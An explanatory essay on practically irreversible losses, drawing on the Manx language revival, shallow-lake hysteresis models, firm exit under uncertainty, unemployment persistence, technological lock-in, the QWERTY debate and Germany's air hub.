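# Soft irreversibility: losses that a society could reverse in principle but not in practice

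## Recoverable in principle and recoverable in practice

Soft irreversibility, or practical irreversibility, describes losses that people could reverse in principle but are very unlikely to reverse within a stated period. No law of nature prevents the reversal, and people could remake whatever was lost. For example, a shipyard closes and its welders retire, or a government dismisses its food inspectors, and decades later nobody has restored either, although anyone could write down the steps. Economists, ecologists and climate scientists have worked on related ideas, but they define "irreversible" in different ways. The Manx language is a useful first case because it partly came back after academics pronounced it dead.

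### The Manx language

Manx, a Gaelic language closely related to Irish and Scottish Gaelic, was for centuries the ordinary speech of the Isle of Man, a small self-governing island between Britain and Ireland. An 1874 estimate put habitual speakers at about 30% of the population. By then, Gell recounts in *A snapshot of Manx*, English was spreading with the growth of towns, trade and tourism, and many families felt they had to choose it. The count of speakers had fallen to 165 by 1961. Ned Maddrell, a fisherman whom most accounts treat as the last traditional native speaker, died on 27 December 1974.

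When he died, the Bible and the Book of Common Prayer already existed in Manx, and the Irish Folklore Commission had sent recording equipment to the island in 1948. Arguably more important, a handful of younger enthusiasts, among them a bank manager named Charles Craine, had travelled round the countryside to learn from elderly speakers. *Manx language renaissance* (2003), a reader's letter in the British education weekly Tes, says, "Unlike Cornish, the chain was never broken." Dolly Pentreath, usually named as the last speaker of Cornish, died in 1777, and the revivalists of that language had no speakers to learn from. They proposed several versions of it before a standard spelling emerged in recent years, according to the University of Leeds' *Rethinking language extinction*.

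Wilson, in *Manx Language Revitalisation*, instead describes a break between the generations of Manx speakers, which meant that the movement needed a solid cohort of younger speakers before the language could return to the home. Both descriptions are fair, because adults kept learning Manx from native speakers, but parents stopped passing it on to their children until activists revived the practice. Harrison (2015), in *Manx's Surprising Revival*, describes an experiment in the 1980s in which some activists spoke only Manx to their own children at home. State schools introduced the language in 1992, and the Bunscoill Ghaelgagh, a primary school that teaches through Manx, opened in 2001.

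Eight years later UNESCO launched an online atlas that sorted some 2,500 endangered languages into five levels, the last of which was "extinct" (UN News, 2009). It listed Manx as extinct. The island's Chief Minister protested, and so did many speakers, including pupils of the Bunscoill, who asked: "if our language is extinct then what language are we writing in?" In August 2009 UNESCO agreed to change the entry to "critically endangered" and to indicate that a revival was under way, according to *UNESCO Do U-Turn on Manx Gaelic Status* (2009). The atlas had already noted that the number of users of revived Manx seemed to be "constantly growing", according to a linguists' blog post, PARADISEC's *Unesco's "Atlas of The World's Languages in Danger"*. The compilers seem to have been judging the speech community that ended with Maddrell, not the revived language that the pupils were writing in.

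The recovery of Manx is easy to overstate. In the 2021 census, 2,223 people, under 3% of the island's population, reported some understanding of the language (Isle of Man Today, *Isle of Man census*). That total includes anyone who can speak, read or write Manx (BBC, *Isle of Man census shows slight rise in population*), and it is a poor guide to fluency. The letter of 2003 gave an estimate of about 60 fluent speakers, at a time when the census already counted well over a thousand people with some knowledge of the language. Wilson regards use outside school as the biggest remaining challenge.

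### Possible, affordable, and wanted

The Manx case shows the difference between three questions that people tend to confuse when they call a loss irreversible: whether restoration is possible at all, whether the people concerned can afford it, and whether anyone will do the work.

On the Isle of Man, the books, the tapes and the learners meant that Manx was always recoverable in principle. Recovering it in practice was less simple. Much of the early work was cheap because volunteers did it, and government support, by Gell's account, goes back only a little over forty years. But schooling costs more than evening classes, and teachers must be paid. *Social change and language revitalization in the Isle of Man* examines how the island's changing economic fortunes influenced the revival, alongside the activists and the government, who usually get the credit. Public money is now fairly easy to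 find. For the Year of the Manx Language, 2026, the organisers drew on a fund that covers up to 80% of the eligible costs of new events, according to Isle of Man Today's *Funding boost for Year of the Manx Language events*.

For most of the century, a lack of willingness was the main obstacle to restoring Manx. There were stories of people throwing stones at Manx speakers in the towns. In *Securing the Future of Manx Gaelic*, Phil Gawne recalls a language that academics had declared dead and that the Manx community itself had rejected. Gawne, who later became a government minister and raised his children as Manx speakers with his wife, began learning only in the late 1970s. He says in Isle of Man Today's *New York Times discovers Manx language is growing* that he felt his identity "being threatened quite dramatically" at the time because his elderly relatives were dying. In his case, the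 wish to restore the language grew out of the same deaths that were making restoration harder. The revival worked because there was a fairly short period when people wanted to restore the language and those who had learned it from native speakers were still there to teach it.

Goodwill was also not enough without organisation. In *I'm Not Dead Yet*, Wilson, Johnson and Sallabank compare the Isle of Man with Jersey and Guernsey and regard coordinated work by activists and governments as vital. Similarly, the ecologists James Miller and Brandon Bestelmeyer observe that whether damaged land can be restored often depends on costs and public support as well as on the state of the ecosystem (cited in Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*).

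### The basic vocabulary

*Recovery* means the return of a stated function to a stated level, whether or not the old form returns. A village that loses its post office has recovered once people can post parcels and collect pensions at the shop counter. The *recovery window* is the period in which the people, records, tools and motives that recovery needs still exist. A town that closes its swimming pool can reopen it the next summer with the same pumps and lifeguards, but after ten years the pumps have seized and the lifeguards have moved away. One loss can have several windows. People can still learn Manx from recordings, although the chance to learn it from a traditional native speaker ended in 1974.

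A system shows *hysteresis* when its state depends on its history, so that removing the cause of a change does not reverse it. For example, roadworks drive a café's regulars to a rival, and the regulars stay there after the roadworks end. The owner must now offer more than before to win them back, and the mathematics of hysteresis deals with how much more. A *tipping point* is the level of pressure at which a system moves to a different stable state. A canoe that leans slightly rights itself, but past a certain angle it rolls over and stays over. Tipping can be reversible. Under a definition that Buhr and colleagues quote from the climate scientist Tim Lenton, some systems return once the pressure falls back below the tipping point, while others need a larger reduction.

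*Path dependence* means that early events shape which outcomes are possible or practical later. A pupil who drops mathematics at fifteen can still become an engineer, but she will need more years of study than her classmates. *Lock-in* is a narrower term for a state that persists because each participant would be worse off leaving than staying. A group of friends may all keep using a messaging app they dislike because whoever leaves first loses touch with the rest. A *ratchet* is a process that moves more easily in one direction than in the other. A cable tie, for example, tightens with a light pull but won't loosen even with a hard one.

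One history can fit several of these terms. Once employers and neighbours on the Isle of Man used English, a family that raised its children in Manx bore the disadvantage alone, which is lock-in. The loss of Manx was also a ratchet, because parents could drop the language within a single generation, while bringing it back into a few homes took decades of organised effort. None of the terms implies that the result is bad. *Irreversibilities in climate action* (Wilson, 2025) lists renewable energy reaching cost parity as an irreversible change, and most people who worry about the climate would welcome it.

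### Final losses, soft losses and slow recoveries

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that if Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, that time is lost forever. A useful concept of irreversibility has to exclude cases like this.

At the other extreme, some losses cannot be undone by any effort. Buhr and colleagues call this "categorical" irreversibility, where no reversal is technically possible, and their standard example is extinction. Once the last members of a species die, no amount of money or public enthusiasm will bring it back. They contrast this with "relative" irreversibility, in which a change is irreversible on the scale that matters to human beings and perhaps reversible beyond it. Soft irreversibility belongs to the relative kind. The boundary can shift, since some people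 claim that "de-extinction" technologies will one day restore vanished species. If they are right, reversing an extinction would also come to depend partly on money and motive. For now, extinction still differs from a loss like that of Manx, which was revived without any new invention.

Scientists often don't make clear which sense they intend. Buhr and colleagues screened 996 articles on human-caused environmental change and found 91 that made substantive use of the concepts, of which 74.7% gave no definition. Where definitions exist, they can differ enough to change whether a loss counts as irreversible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, said in its fifth assessment that a disturbed state is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the disturbance took. Its sixth assessment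 instead compared recovery time with the "time scale of interest". Suppose that a fire destroys a wood in an afternoon and the wood needs eighty years to grow back. Read literally, the older comparison makes the loss irreversible, because regrowth takes far longer than the fire did. Under the newer wording, the loss is irreversible for a forester with a twenty-year plan but reversible for a planner who thinks in centuries.

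The newer wording suits social losses better, because institutions and skills are nearly always quicker to destroy than to build, and a test that compared the two speeds would class almost every such loss as irreversible. But both wordings refer to recovery by natural processes, such as trees seeding themselves. A food inspectorate comes back only if somebody decides to rebuild it, so the definition for social losses has to include how likely people are to act.

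This also helps to separate a soft loss from a slow recovery. Twenty years after the fire the wood yields little timber, but it is closer to its old state every year and needs no new decision to keep going. In a soft loss, no recovery is under way, or each attempt fails because something it needs has disappeared. The shortfall may be the same in both cases, so a single measurement is not enough to distinguish them. One has to look at the direction of change and at whether the means of recovery are intact. By this test, Manx now looks like a slow recovery. The Bunscoill recently marked its twenty-fifth anniversary, and its headteacher reports in Manx Radio's *Number of students studying Manx after leaving Bunscoill 'continuing to grow'* that more pupils are carrying on with the language afterwards. A summer school that began with 20 students in 2023 drew 75 in 2026, according to *Record attendance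 at Manx language summer school as interest grows* (Gilbert, 2026). This growth is weaker evidence than it first appears, because about a third of the 75 came from off the island.

### Irreversible relative to what

A claim that a loss is irreversible is incomplete unless it specifies a function, a group of people able to act, a budget and a period. Any formal test of the claim has to set all four first.

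Whether the loss of Manx is reversible in practice depends mostly on which function of the language is meant. As a boy, Maddrell interpreted for older villagers who could not speak English. A community of that kind has not returned and very probably will not, so if "Manx" means the everyday language of a village that knows no other, there are good grounds to call its loss practically irreversible. However, children at the school now learn arithmetic in Manx, so the language has been revived for that use.

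The island governs itself and runs its own schools, so the revivalists had a local government they could lobby. UN News reported in 2009 that nearly 200 languages had fewer than ten speakers. Many of those speakers presumably have no such government, and a similar set of tapes and books might not lead to a revival of their languages. The budget is also partly a matter of choice. Buhr and colleagues note that a change may be called "irreversible" simply because those involved have decided it is too costly to reverse.

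The choice of period alone can change whether a loss counts as recoverable in practice. The Bunscoill opened 27 years after Maddrell's death. An observer in 1974 would have been right to predict that Manx would not be a language of schooling within a decade, but wrong to predict the same for the next thirty years. No choice of period is neutral. Buhr and colleagues describe two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

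### Why the distinction matters for planning

Much sensible policy consists of waiting for better information and repairing whatever goes wrong in the meantime. Sunstein calls this "wait and learn" and accepts that it is often reasonable. He argues that it fails when the results of waiting are irreversible or very expensive to reverse. It can then be worth paying something early to keep a choice open, a payment that economists call option value. Soft losses add a difficulty, because the damage may remove the means of repair. A plan to rebuild an inspectorate "if it turns out that we need it" depends on former inspectors being there to train the new ones. Preserving such means costs money, some of it spent on options that nobody ever uses, but it can still be far cheaper than keeping the whole function going. The recordings of 1948 did not stop the decline of Manx, and the number of speakers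 fell from 355 in 1951 to 165 ten years later. But if the Folklore Commission had waited until the 1990s, when the language was popular again, it would have found willing pupils and a supportive government, and no traditional native speaker to record.

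## Hysteresis and the cost of going back

A policy of waiting and repairing damage later takes more effort in a system with hysteresis, because removing the cause does not by itself undo the damage. The further effort needed can range from slight to unlimited. Ecologists have studied hysteresis closely in shallow lakes, and economists use the term for firms that close and for unemployment that outlasts a recession.

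### A lake with two stable states

A healthy shallow lake has clear water and plants growing on its bottom. Fertiliser from farms and waste water from towns carry phosphorus into the lake, which feeds algae. For years the lake may look much the same. Then it turns green and stays green, even after farms and towns cut their phosphorus to a level that the clear lake used to tolerate. One reason is that the algae block the light, so the bottom plants die, and the water fleas that used to eat algae disappear with them.

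Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, turned this process into a mathematical model. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, use a simplified form:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The inflow from farms and towns is a. The term bx is the phosphorus that settles on the bottom or flows out, and b is the rate of removal. The last term is recycling, the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. In the units of the equation, recycling never exceeds 1, and it equals one half when x is 1.

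Without the recycling term, the lake would settle at a single pollution level, and halving the inflow would halve the pollution. Recycling is tiny when the water is clean, rises steeply at middling levels, and flattens out when the water is very dirty, because the sediment can release only so much. Removal rises in proportion to x. The S-shaped curve of gains can cross the straight line of losses three times, so the lake can have three pollution levels at which gains and losses balance.

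With b = 0.52 and an inflow of 0.05, the balance points are at about 0.13, 0.58 and 1.31. If a storm washes extra phosphorus into the clear lake and pushes x from 0.13 to 0.3, removal runs at 0.156 while inflow and recycling together supply only 0.133, so pollution falls back to 0.13. If the storm pushes x to 0.8, inflow and recycling supply 0.440 against a removal of 0.416, and pollution keeps rising until it reaches 1.31. The same inflow can therefore leave the lake clear at 0.13 or green at 1.31, depending on which side of 0.58 its history has put it.

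Now suppose there is no storm and the farms slowly increase the inflow. The clear resting level rises and the dividing line falls until they meet, at an inflow of about 0.074. Beyond that point the clear state no longer exists, and x climbs from about 0.31 to about 1.44. Cutting the inflow back to 0.07 leaves the lake green, because the green state also exists at that inflow and disappears only below about 0.020. To get the clear lake back, the farms must cut the inflow by nearly three-quarters from its level just before the lake tipped. The cut can be temporary, since once the lake has cleared, it will stay clear at any inflow up to about 0.074.

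### Three classes of lake

How hard it is to go back depends on the rate of removal. Mäler and colleagues work mainly with b = 0.6, and the other rows of this table follow from the same equation.

| Rate of removal (b) | The lake tips when the inflow passes | It clears when the inflow falls below | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | never tips | not applicable | reversible |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | hysteretic |
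| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | hysteretic |
| 0.48 | 0.062 | no inflow of zero or more is low enough | irreversible |

When b is above about 0.65 (exactly, 3√3/8), there is one resting level for each inflow. Such a lake can still become filthy, but it recovers along the path by which it declined. When b is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake recovers only if the inflow is cut below the level at which it tipped. At 0.5 or below, the green state persists even if the inflow stops completely. With b = 0.48 and no inflow, the sediment alone keeps x at 1.33. In the model, the lake would clear at an inflow of about −0.020, but farmers cannot cut the inflow below zero.

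The last two rows matter most for planning. At an inflow of 0.05, the clear lake with b = 0.52 rests at a pollution level of 0.13 and the one with b = 0.48 rests at 0.15. Someone who tested the water in both would have little reason to suspect that only one of them could recover from tipping.

*Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), a survey of this research, calls a lake irreversible if it cannot recover through a reduction of the phosphorus inflow alone. Other remedies may work. Mäler and colleagues suggest releasing a certain type of fish, which would change b, and raising b from 0.48 to 0.52 would move the lake in the table back into the hysteretic class. Engineers could also remove phosphorus directly. With b = 0.48 and no inflow, the dividing line is at 0.75, so the lake would recover on its own once they had brought x below that level. An irreversible lake in this sense may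 therefore be a soft loss, provided that someone is willing to pay for a different remedy.

Shared ownership makes the loss even harder to reverse. Mäler and colleagues imagine two communities that both want farmland and clean water, with b = 0.6. Their best joint choice is a total inflow of 0.100, just below the tipping point. If each community looks after only its own interests, they can end up with either a clear lake at an inflow of 0.101 or a green lake at 0.211, with much lower welfare. In both cases, neither community would change course on its own. To escape from the green lake, they would have to cooperate and keep the inflow below 0.090 for a while before raising it to 0.100.

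### What real lakes do

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which averages 1.5 metres deep, seems to have followed such a loop. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, report that its bottom plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only once it fell below 0.10. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus load by about two-thirds. The algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky and was not clear across the whole lake until 1996.

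The main obstacle was mud stirred up by the wind and by bream, a fish that feeds on the lake bottom, rather than the obstacle in the equation. The lake cleared after commercial fishing had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. It also went through an intermediate stage, with clear water over the plants and murky water in the deeper parts. Ibelings and colleagues accept that field data alone cannot formally prove cause and effect.

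In Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, the sediment does seem to have delayed recovery. A treatment plant built in 1973 cut external phosphorus by 80%, but phosphorus recycled from the sediment was still preventing recovery in 1981, according to Meyers, of the Australian research agency CSIRO. Sometimes the inflow itself is hard to cut, because farmland stores phosphorus too. Stephen Carpenter, the lead author of the 1999 model, argues that this kind of pollution will not reverse without substantial changes in soil management. Recovery could take a thousand years, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*.

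These are individual lakes, and people tend to write up the ones that are hard to restore. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked at 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They reasoned that one year's weather can blur the difference between two stable states, so averaging over several years should make two groups of lakes easier to see. Their tests could detect two states in simulated data that contained them, but found no second group in the real data. Among the 99 lakes with five years of measurements, nutrients explained about 71% of the variation in algae in a single year and about 84% in the five-year averages, as one would expect if algae simply rose and fell with nutrients.

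This is strong evidence that shallow lakes, which ecologists generally regard as the best example of the theory, do not normally have two stable states, but it is weaker evidence about any one lake. A survey of many lakes could miss a few that behave like Veluwe, and Veluwe's record tracks a single lake through both decline and recovery.

### Firms that close and stay closed

Hysteresis can occur without any feedback. In *Entry And Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1988) derives it from the choices of a single firm that faces a changing price.

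Let w be the firm's running cost per unit of output, r the interest rate, k the one-off cost of entering the market and l the one-off cost of leaving it. Suppose first that everyone expects today's price to last forever. A newcomer has to cover its running cost and the interest on the entry cost, so it enters when the price is above w + rk. An existing firm cannot get k back. It tolerates a loss smaller than the interest on the cost of leaving, so it leaves when the price is below w − rl. At any price in between, no firm enters or leaves.

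If the running cost is 1, entry costs 4, leaving is free and the interest rate is 2.5%, the firm enters when the price is above 1.10 and leaves when it is below 1.00, which is a small gap.

Uncertainty makes the gap between the entry and exit prices much wider. If the price might fall, a newcomer gains by waiting, because it may avoid spending 4 to enter a market that is about to collapse. An existing firm gains by holding on, because if it closes and the price then recovers, it must pay the 4 again to re-enter. For a price with no trend and a typical variation of 10% a year, Dixit's model with these costs gives an entry price of about 1.47 and an exit price of about 0.77, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.70. Dixit found significant hysteresis even when entry costs were small.

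If the price falls from 1.20 to 0.75 in a slump, the firm closes, and it does not reopen when the price returns to 1.20, even though the market is the same as before. A government that wanted the firm to reopen could subsidise the price up to 1.47. It could also promise a permanent price of 1.15, which would be enough if investors believed it, because they would no longer have a reason to wait.

The same gap also keeps firms from closing. In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), Dixit observes that firms often stay in business for long periods while losing money. Uncertainty makes closures rarer but also harder to reverse. Unlike the green lake with b = 0.48, Dixit's firm will always reopen if the price rises high enough.

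### Unemployment that outlasts its cause

British unemployment never rose above 3.3% between 1945 and 1970. By the mid-1980s it was about 12%, and across the Common Market the rate had doubled in the 1970s and then doubled again. The many causes included higher oil prices, slower productivity growth, and tight budgets and monetary policy in the 1980s. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) tried to explain why the effects lasted so long. Most theories of the time assumed a "natural" rate of unemployment, at which inflation holds steady and to which the economy tends to return. Blanchard and Summers proposed that the natural rate itself follows actual unemployment, so a decade of high unemployment raises the level to which the economy returns.

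Strictly defined, hysteresis in unemployment means that the effect of a shock never fades. Blanchard and Summers use the word more loosely, for effects that fade very slowly. From about a century of data, they estimate that 93% of a deviation in British unemployment carried over from one year to the next, and 90% in the United States. At those rates, half of a shock would remain after nine and a half years in Britain and six and a half in the United States. However, they trace most of this persistence to a few large shifts in the average level, and they do not believe the data can show whether high unemployment or something else caused those shifts.

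Blanchard and Summers consider three explanations for the persistence. One is that firms scrap machinery in a slump and later have too little equipment to employ everyone. They are sceptical of this, because countries that had invested very little in the 1930s still recovered quickly when they rearmed, and many reached full employment after 1945 despite losing much of their civilian capital in the war.

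Unemployment may also persist because people who are out of work lose skills, become discouraged or retire early. Blanchard and Summers think this accounts for some of the persistence, though probably not all. Hysteresis can also be beneficial. American women who had been old enough to work during the Second World War were more likely to be in the labour force in 1950 than expected from pre-war trends, while those who had been too young were less likely.

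Blanchard and Summers favour an explanation based on who sets wages. Suppose that 100 workers bargain with a firm, and that a recession costs ten of them their jobs. The remaining 90 now bargain for their own jobs and pay. When demand recovers as expected, they ask for higher wages, and the firm has no reason to rehire the ten. In the extreme version of the model, where anyone who is laid off immediately loses all influence, employment moves from one level to another with no tendency to return. If the ten kept their influence forever, employment would fluctuate around a fixed level instead. The persistence therefore depends on a rule about membership, which people could change. A companion paper, *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (1986), also discusses the idea that the long-term unemployed do much less to hold wages down than people who have just lost their jobs.

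Unlike the lake, the wage model has no tipping point, so small shocks leave lasting marks as well as large ones, and an unexpected boom of the same size as the slump could undo the damage. Some historical evidence supports this. Unemployment in the United States fell drastically in 1939 and 1940, mostly because of higher demand, after seeming permanent for a decade. British unemployment also fell eventually, to around 5% in the early 2000s. That is hard to reconcile with damage that never fades, but the rate was still above the post-war peak of 3.3%. The recovery also came too late for many workers, since people who lost their jobs at fifty in 1981 had reached pension age by then.

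### From lakes to societies

Some researchers object to comparing a bankrupt town or a distrustful neighbourhood to a lake that has passed a tipping point. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the idea of tipping points oversimplifies the varied behaviour of natural and human systems. Hodbod, Milkoreit and colleagues are more sympathetic to the idea in *Principles for a Case Study Approach to Social Tipping Points*, but they concede that nobody has yet presented a convincing empirical case of social tipping, which they attribute mostly to methodological barriers.

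The objection is a good one, because phosphorus follows the same rules whether its level is rising or falling, whereas people remember what happened, anticipate what comes next and sometimes change the rules. A society may also have many stable arrangements, and its parts may tip at different times, so the national total can decline smoothly even if each town collapses suddenly. Social losses may still be hard to reverse. Dixit's firm stays closed without any tipping point, so the persistence of a loss doesn't show that a society has two stable states.

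Hodbod and colleagues list four things to look for: multiple stable states, self-reinforcing feedback, abrupt change and limited reversibility. One might measure these in a town's bus network, for example. When passengers leave, the operator cuts services, and then more passengers leave. Researchers would need to record the subsidy and the number of journeys for years, as the subsidy falls and then rises again. If journeys collapse when the subsidy drops below £40 per resident and recover only when it passes £70, the network at least appears to show hysteresis.

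That appearance could be misleading. Passengers may take time to notice that the buses are back, so the subsidy has to stay at its restored level long enough to tell a slow recovery from no recovery. More residents may also have bought cars for reasons unrelated to the buses, in which case the cause of the loss is still present.

The feedback also has to be strong enough. If a 10% cut in services drives away 5% of passengers, and the operator responds with a further cut of 2.5%, each round is a quarter the size of the one before and the decline soon stops. Two stable states require some range in which each round of cuts is larger than the last. The equivalent condition in the lake model is that b is below 0.65. Researchers could estimate the strength of the feedback from ticket sales and timetables.

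With data from hundreds of towns, they could also use Davidson and colleagues' tests. Towns with similar subsidies should fall into a busy group and an empty group, and the two should become more distinct as the data are averaged over more years. Few social records are good enough for this. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) points out that surveys and interviews are expensive and tend to be irregular, so they are often too infrequent to detect a transition, let alone the statistical warning signs that may come before one.

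An experiment would be more convincing than any of these records. The town could make its buses free and frequent for two years and then return to the old fares and subsidy. Ridership will drift back to its old level if there is only one stable state, but if there are two and the temporary change was large enough, the buses will stay full because the extra passengers now pay for the services that attract them.

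## Path dependence and ratchets

Two years of free buses would be a large, deliberate intervention. When each step builds on earlier ones, a much smaller change can have a lasting effect if it comes early, and it becomes harder to undo the longer people wait. The simplest model of this uses an urn and coloured balls.

### Drawing from the urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red always equals red's current share of the balls, so each red draw makes another red draw more likely.

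If the first three draws are all red, which happens one time in four (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), the urn holds four red balls and one blue, so red's share is 80%. On the next draw, that share rises to 5/6 with probability 4/5 or falls to 4/6 with probability 1/5, so its expected value is still 4/5. Every later draw also leaves the expected share unchanged, so red's expected final share is 80%.

The actual share settles at a value that differs from one run to the next. Before anyone draws, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If the final share is p, the chance of three opening reds is p³, so after three reds the probability density of p is 4p³, which favours high values. The area under that curve between 0 and 1/2 is 1/16. After three opening reds, red therefore ends up with a majority in 15 cases out of 16, although neither colour had an advantage at the start.

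Three reds in a row matter much less later on. In an urn with 50 balls of each colour, they would raise red's share to only 51.5%. The lead also becomes harder to undo. Right after the third draw, someone could restore an even split by adding three blue balls. Once the urn holds 800 red and 200 blue, doing so would take 600.

### How one option takes the whole market

Blue nearly always keeps some share of this urn. Its share can shrink towards zero if the chance of drawing a colour is instead proportional to the square of its number of balls. With four red balls and one blue, the chance of drawing red is then 16/17, or 94%, and the chance that blue is never drawn again is about 76%. In the original urn, blue is certain to be drawn again eventually.

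Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, applied this kind of reasoning to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes the model in detail. Half of the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each buys once.

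Suppose, for illustration, that each of two technologies, A and B, is worth 8 to buyers who prefer it and 5 to those who don't, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter. At first everyone buys their own favourite, and the lead goes up and down like a tally of coin tosses. If A happens to get more than 30 adopters ahead, its extra adopters outweigh the difference in taste, and from then on everyone buys A, even those who prefer B. On average, one technology takes over after about 960 purchases.

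When A's lead reaches 31, the next buyer who prefers B would choose it if it were subsidized by slightly more than 0.1. After another thousand purchases, the subsidy would have to exceed 100. Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies cannot reverse this kind of lock-in.

Some technologies become less attractive as more people use them. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as good dam sites run out. When two such technologies compete, buyers turn to whichever has fewer users, the market splits about evenly, and the order in which buyers arrived stops mattering. Both technologies may also survive if the benefits of wider adoption level off.

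The worse technology can win. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes, A starts out worth 10 and gains 0.01 per adopter, and B starts out worth 9 and gains 0.05. Everyone buys A, which is worth 20 after a thousand purchases, whereas B would have been worth 59. But in the model, nobody owns either technology and buyers consider only what each is worth today. An owner of B who could foresee its improvement would have good reason to sell it cheaply at first.

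Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes a possible real-world example. The US Navy developed light-water reactors for its submarines, which gave the technology a long head start when a civilian market appeared. Light-water reactors came to dominate that market, although Cowan reports that other designs are considered better.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of path dependence is the keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traces the standard English layout to Christopher Sholes, who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and competitors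 soon had designs that avoided the jamming.

Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and typists first learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices then wanted machines that matched the typists they could hire, and typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had. Retraining typists was expensive and changing the keys on new machines was cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. By about 1905 the main makers of rival designs were offering QWERTY too.

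David also argued that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that the gains from August Dvorak's layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. They objected to the Navy study partly because Dvorak apparently had some role in overseeing it, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

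Earle Strong later ran a more careful test for the US General Services Administration. His typists needed 100 hours on the Dvorak layout to regain their old speed. *Dvorak keyboard layout* recounts that he then gave them further training alongside QWERTY typists of equal ability and found no advantage for Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out facts about Strong.

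Few employers tried retraining, which is odd if it really paid for itself in ten days. David attributes this to the risk that a firm would pay for the training and then lose the typist to a competitor. That may explain the firms' reluctance, but it is not evidence that Dvorak is faster. The case for harm is therefore weak. David's account of how QWERTY won is stronger, because it would hold even if the two layouts were equally good.

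### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis thought economists were using evidence that history matters to support a much stronger claim, that markets make avoidable mistakes. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they separate three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with VHS and Beta, two competing home video formats.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. VHS's win over Beta would be an example if the two formats were equally good and chance decided between them. In second-degree path dependence, people later regret the choice but could not have known better at the time. For example, Beta might have turned out to have more potential than anyone realised when VHS took over. In third-degree path dependence, people knew enough to choose an available better option but still did not get it. This could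 have happened if most buyers preferred Beta but did not know that the others did too. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves deny that VHS was inferior.

Only third-degree path dependence involves a remediable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis do not count staying put as an error if organising a switch would cost more than the switch is worth. This makes third-degree cases rare partly by definition. But the category does include cases in which a better option was feasible in the past and no longer is, and some soft losses are of this kind.

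Suppose a council sells the land under a closed railway, despite a reliable forecast that the town will need the line again in twenty years. By then there are houses on the route, and reopening the line would cost more than it is worth. Leaving the line closed is then the right decision, but selling the land was an avoidable error. Without the forecast, the sale would be a case of second-degree path dependence. If buses turned out to serve the town just as well, the path dependence would be first-degree.

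### Why Germany's air hub stayed in Frankfurt

The division of Germany comes closer to an experiment than the history of the typewriter does, because a large shock hit one city and was later mostly reversed. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007) uses this case to study the country's air hub, the airport where passengers change planes.

In 1937 Berlin had the largest airport in Europe and 30.8% of German air passengers, while Frankfurt had 9.5%. After the war West Berlin was surrounded by East German territory. In 1948 the US military chose Frankfurt as its European air transport terminal. Redding and colleagues consider this the most likely reason that the hub moved there rather than to Hamburg, Munich or Cologne, which had similar pre-war traffic. By 1988 Frankfurt had 36.5% of West German passengers and Berlin had 8.4%. Germany reunified in 1990, and parliament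 soon voted to move back to Berlin, but the air hub stayed in Frankfurt.

Redding and colleagues measured the effect of each event by comparing trends in passenger shares at the ten main airports. Between the pre-war years and the division, Berlin's trend fell by 2.7 percentage points a year and Frankfurt's rose by 0.4, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They then compared the 1980s with 1992 to 2002 and found that reunification had no detectable effect on either city's trend.

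There is little evidence that Frankfurt had become a better location than Berlin for Germany's leading airport. In the 15 other European countries studied, the leading airport of 1937 was still the leading one in 2002, and it was always in the largest city. Frankfurt is hardly better placed for long journeys, since its average distance to the study's destinations is 3,818 kilometres, against 3,838 for Berlin. Berlin also had more local passengers in 2002, with 5.07 million departures by people who had travelled less than 50 kilometres to the airport, against 4.55 million in Frankfurt. Frankfurt was ahead because of passengers who changed planes there or came from further away.

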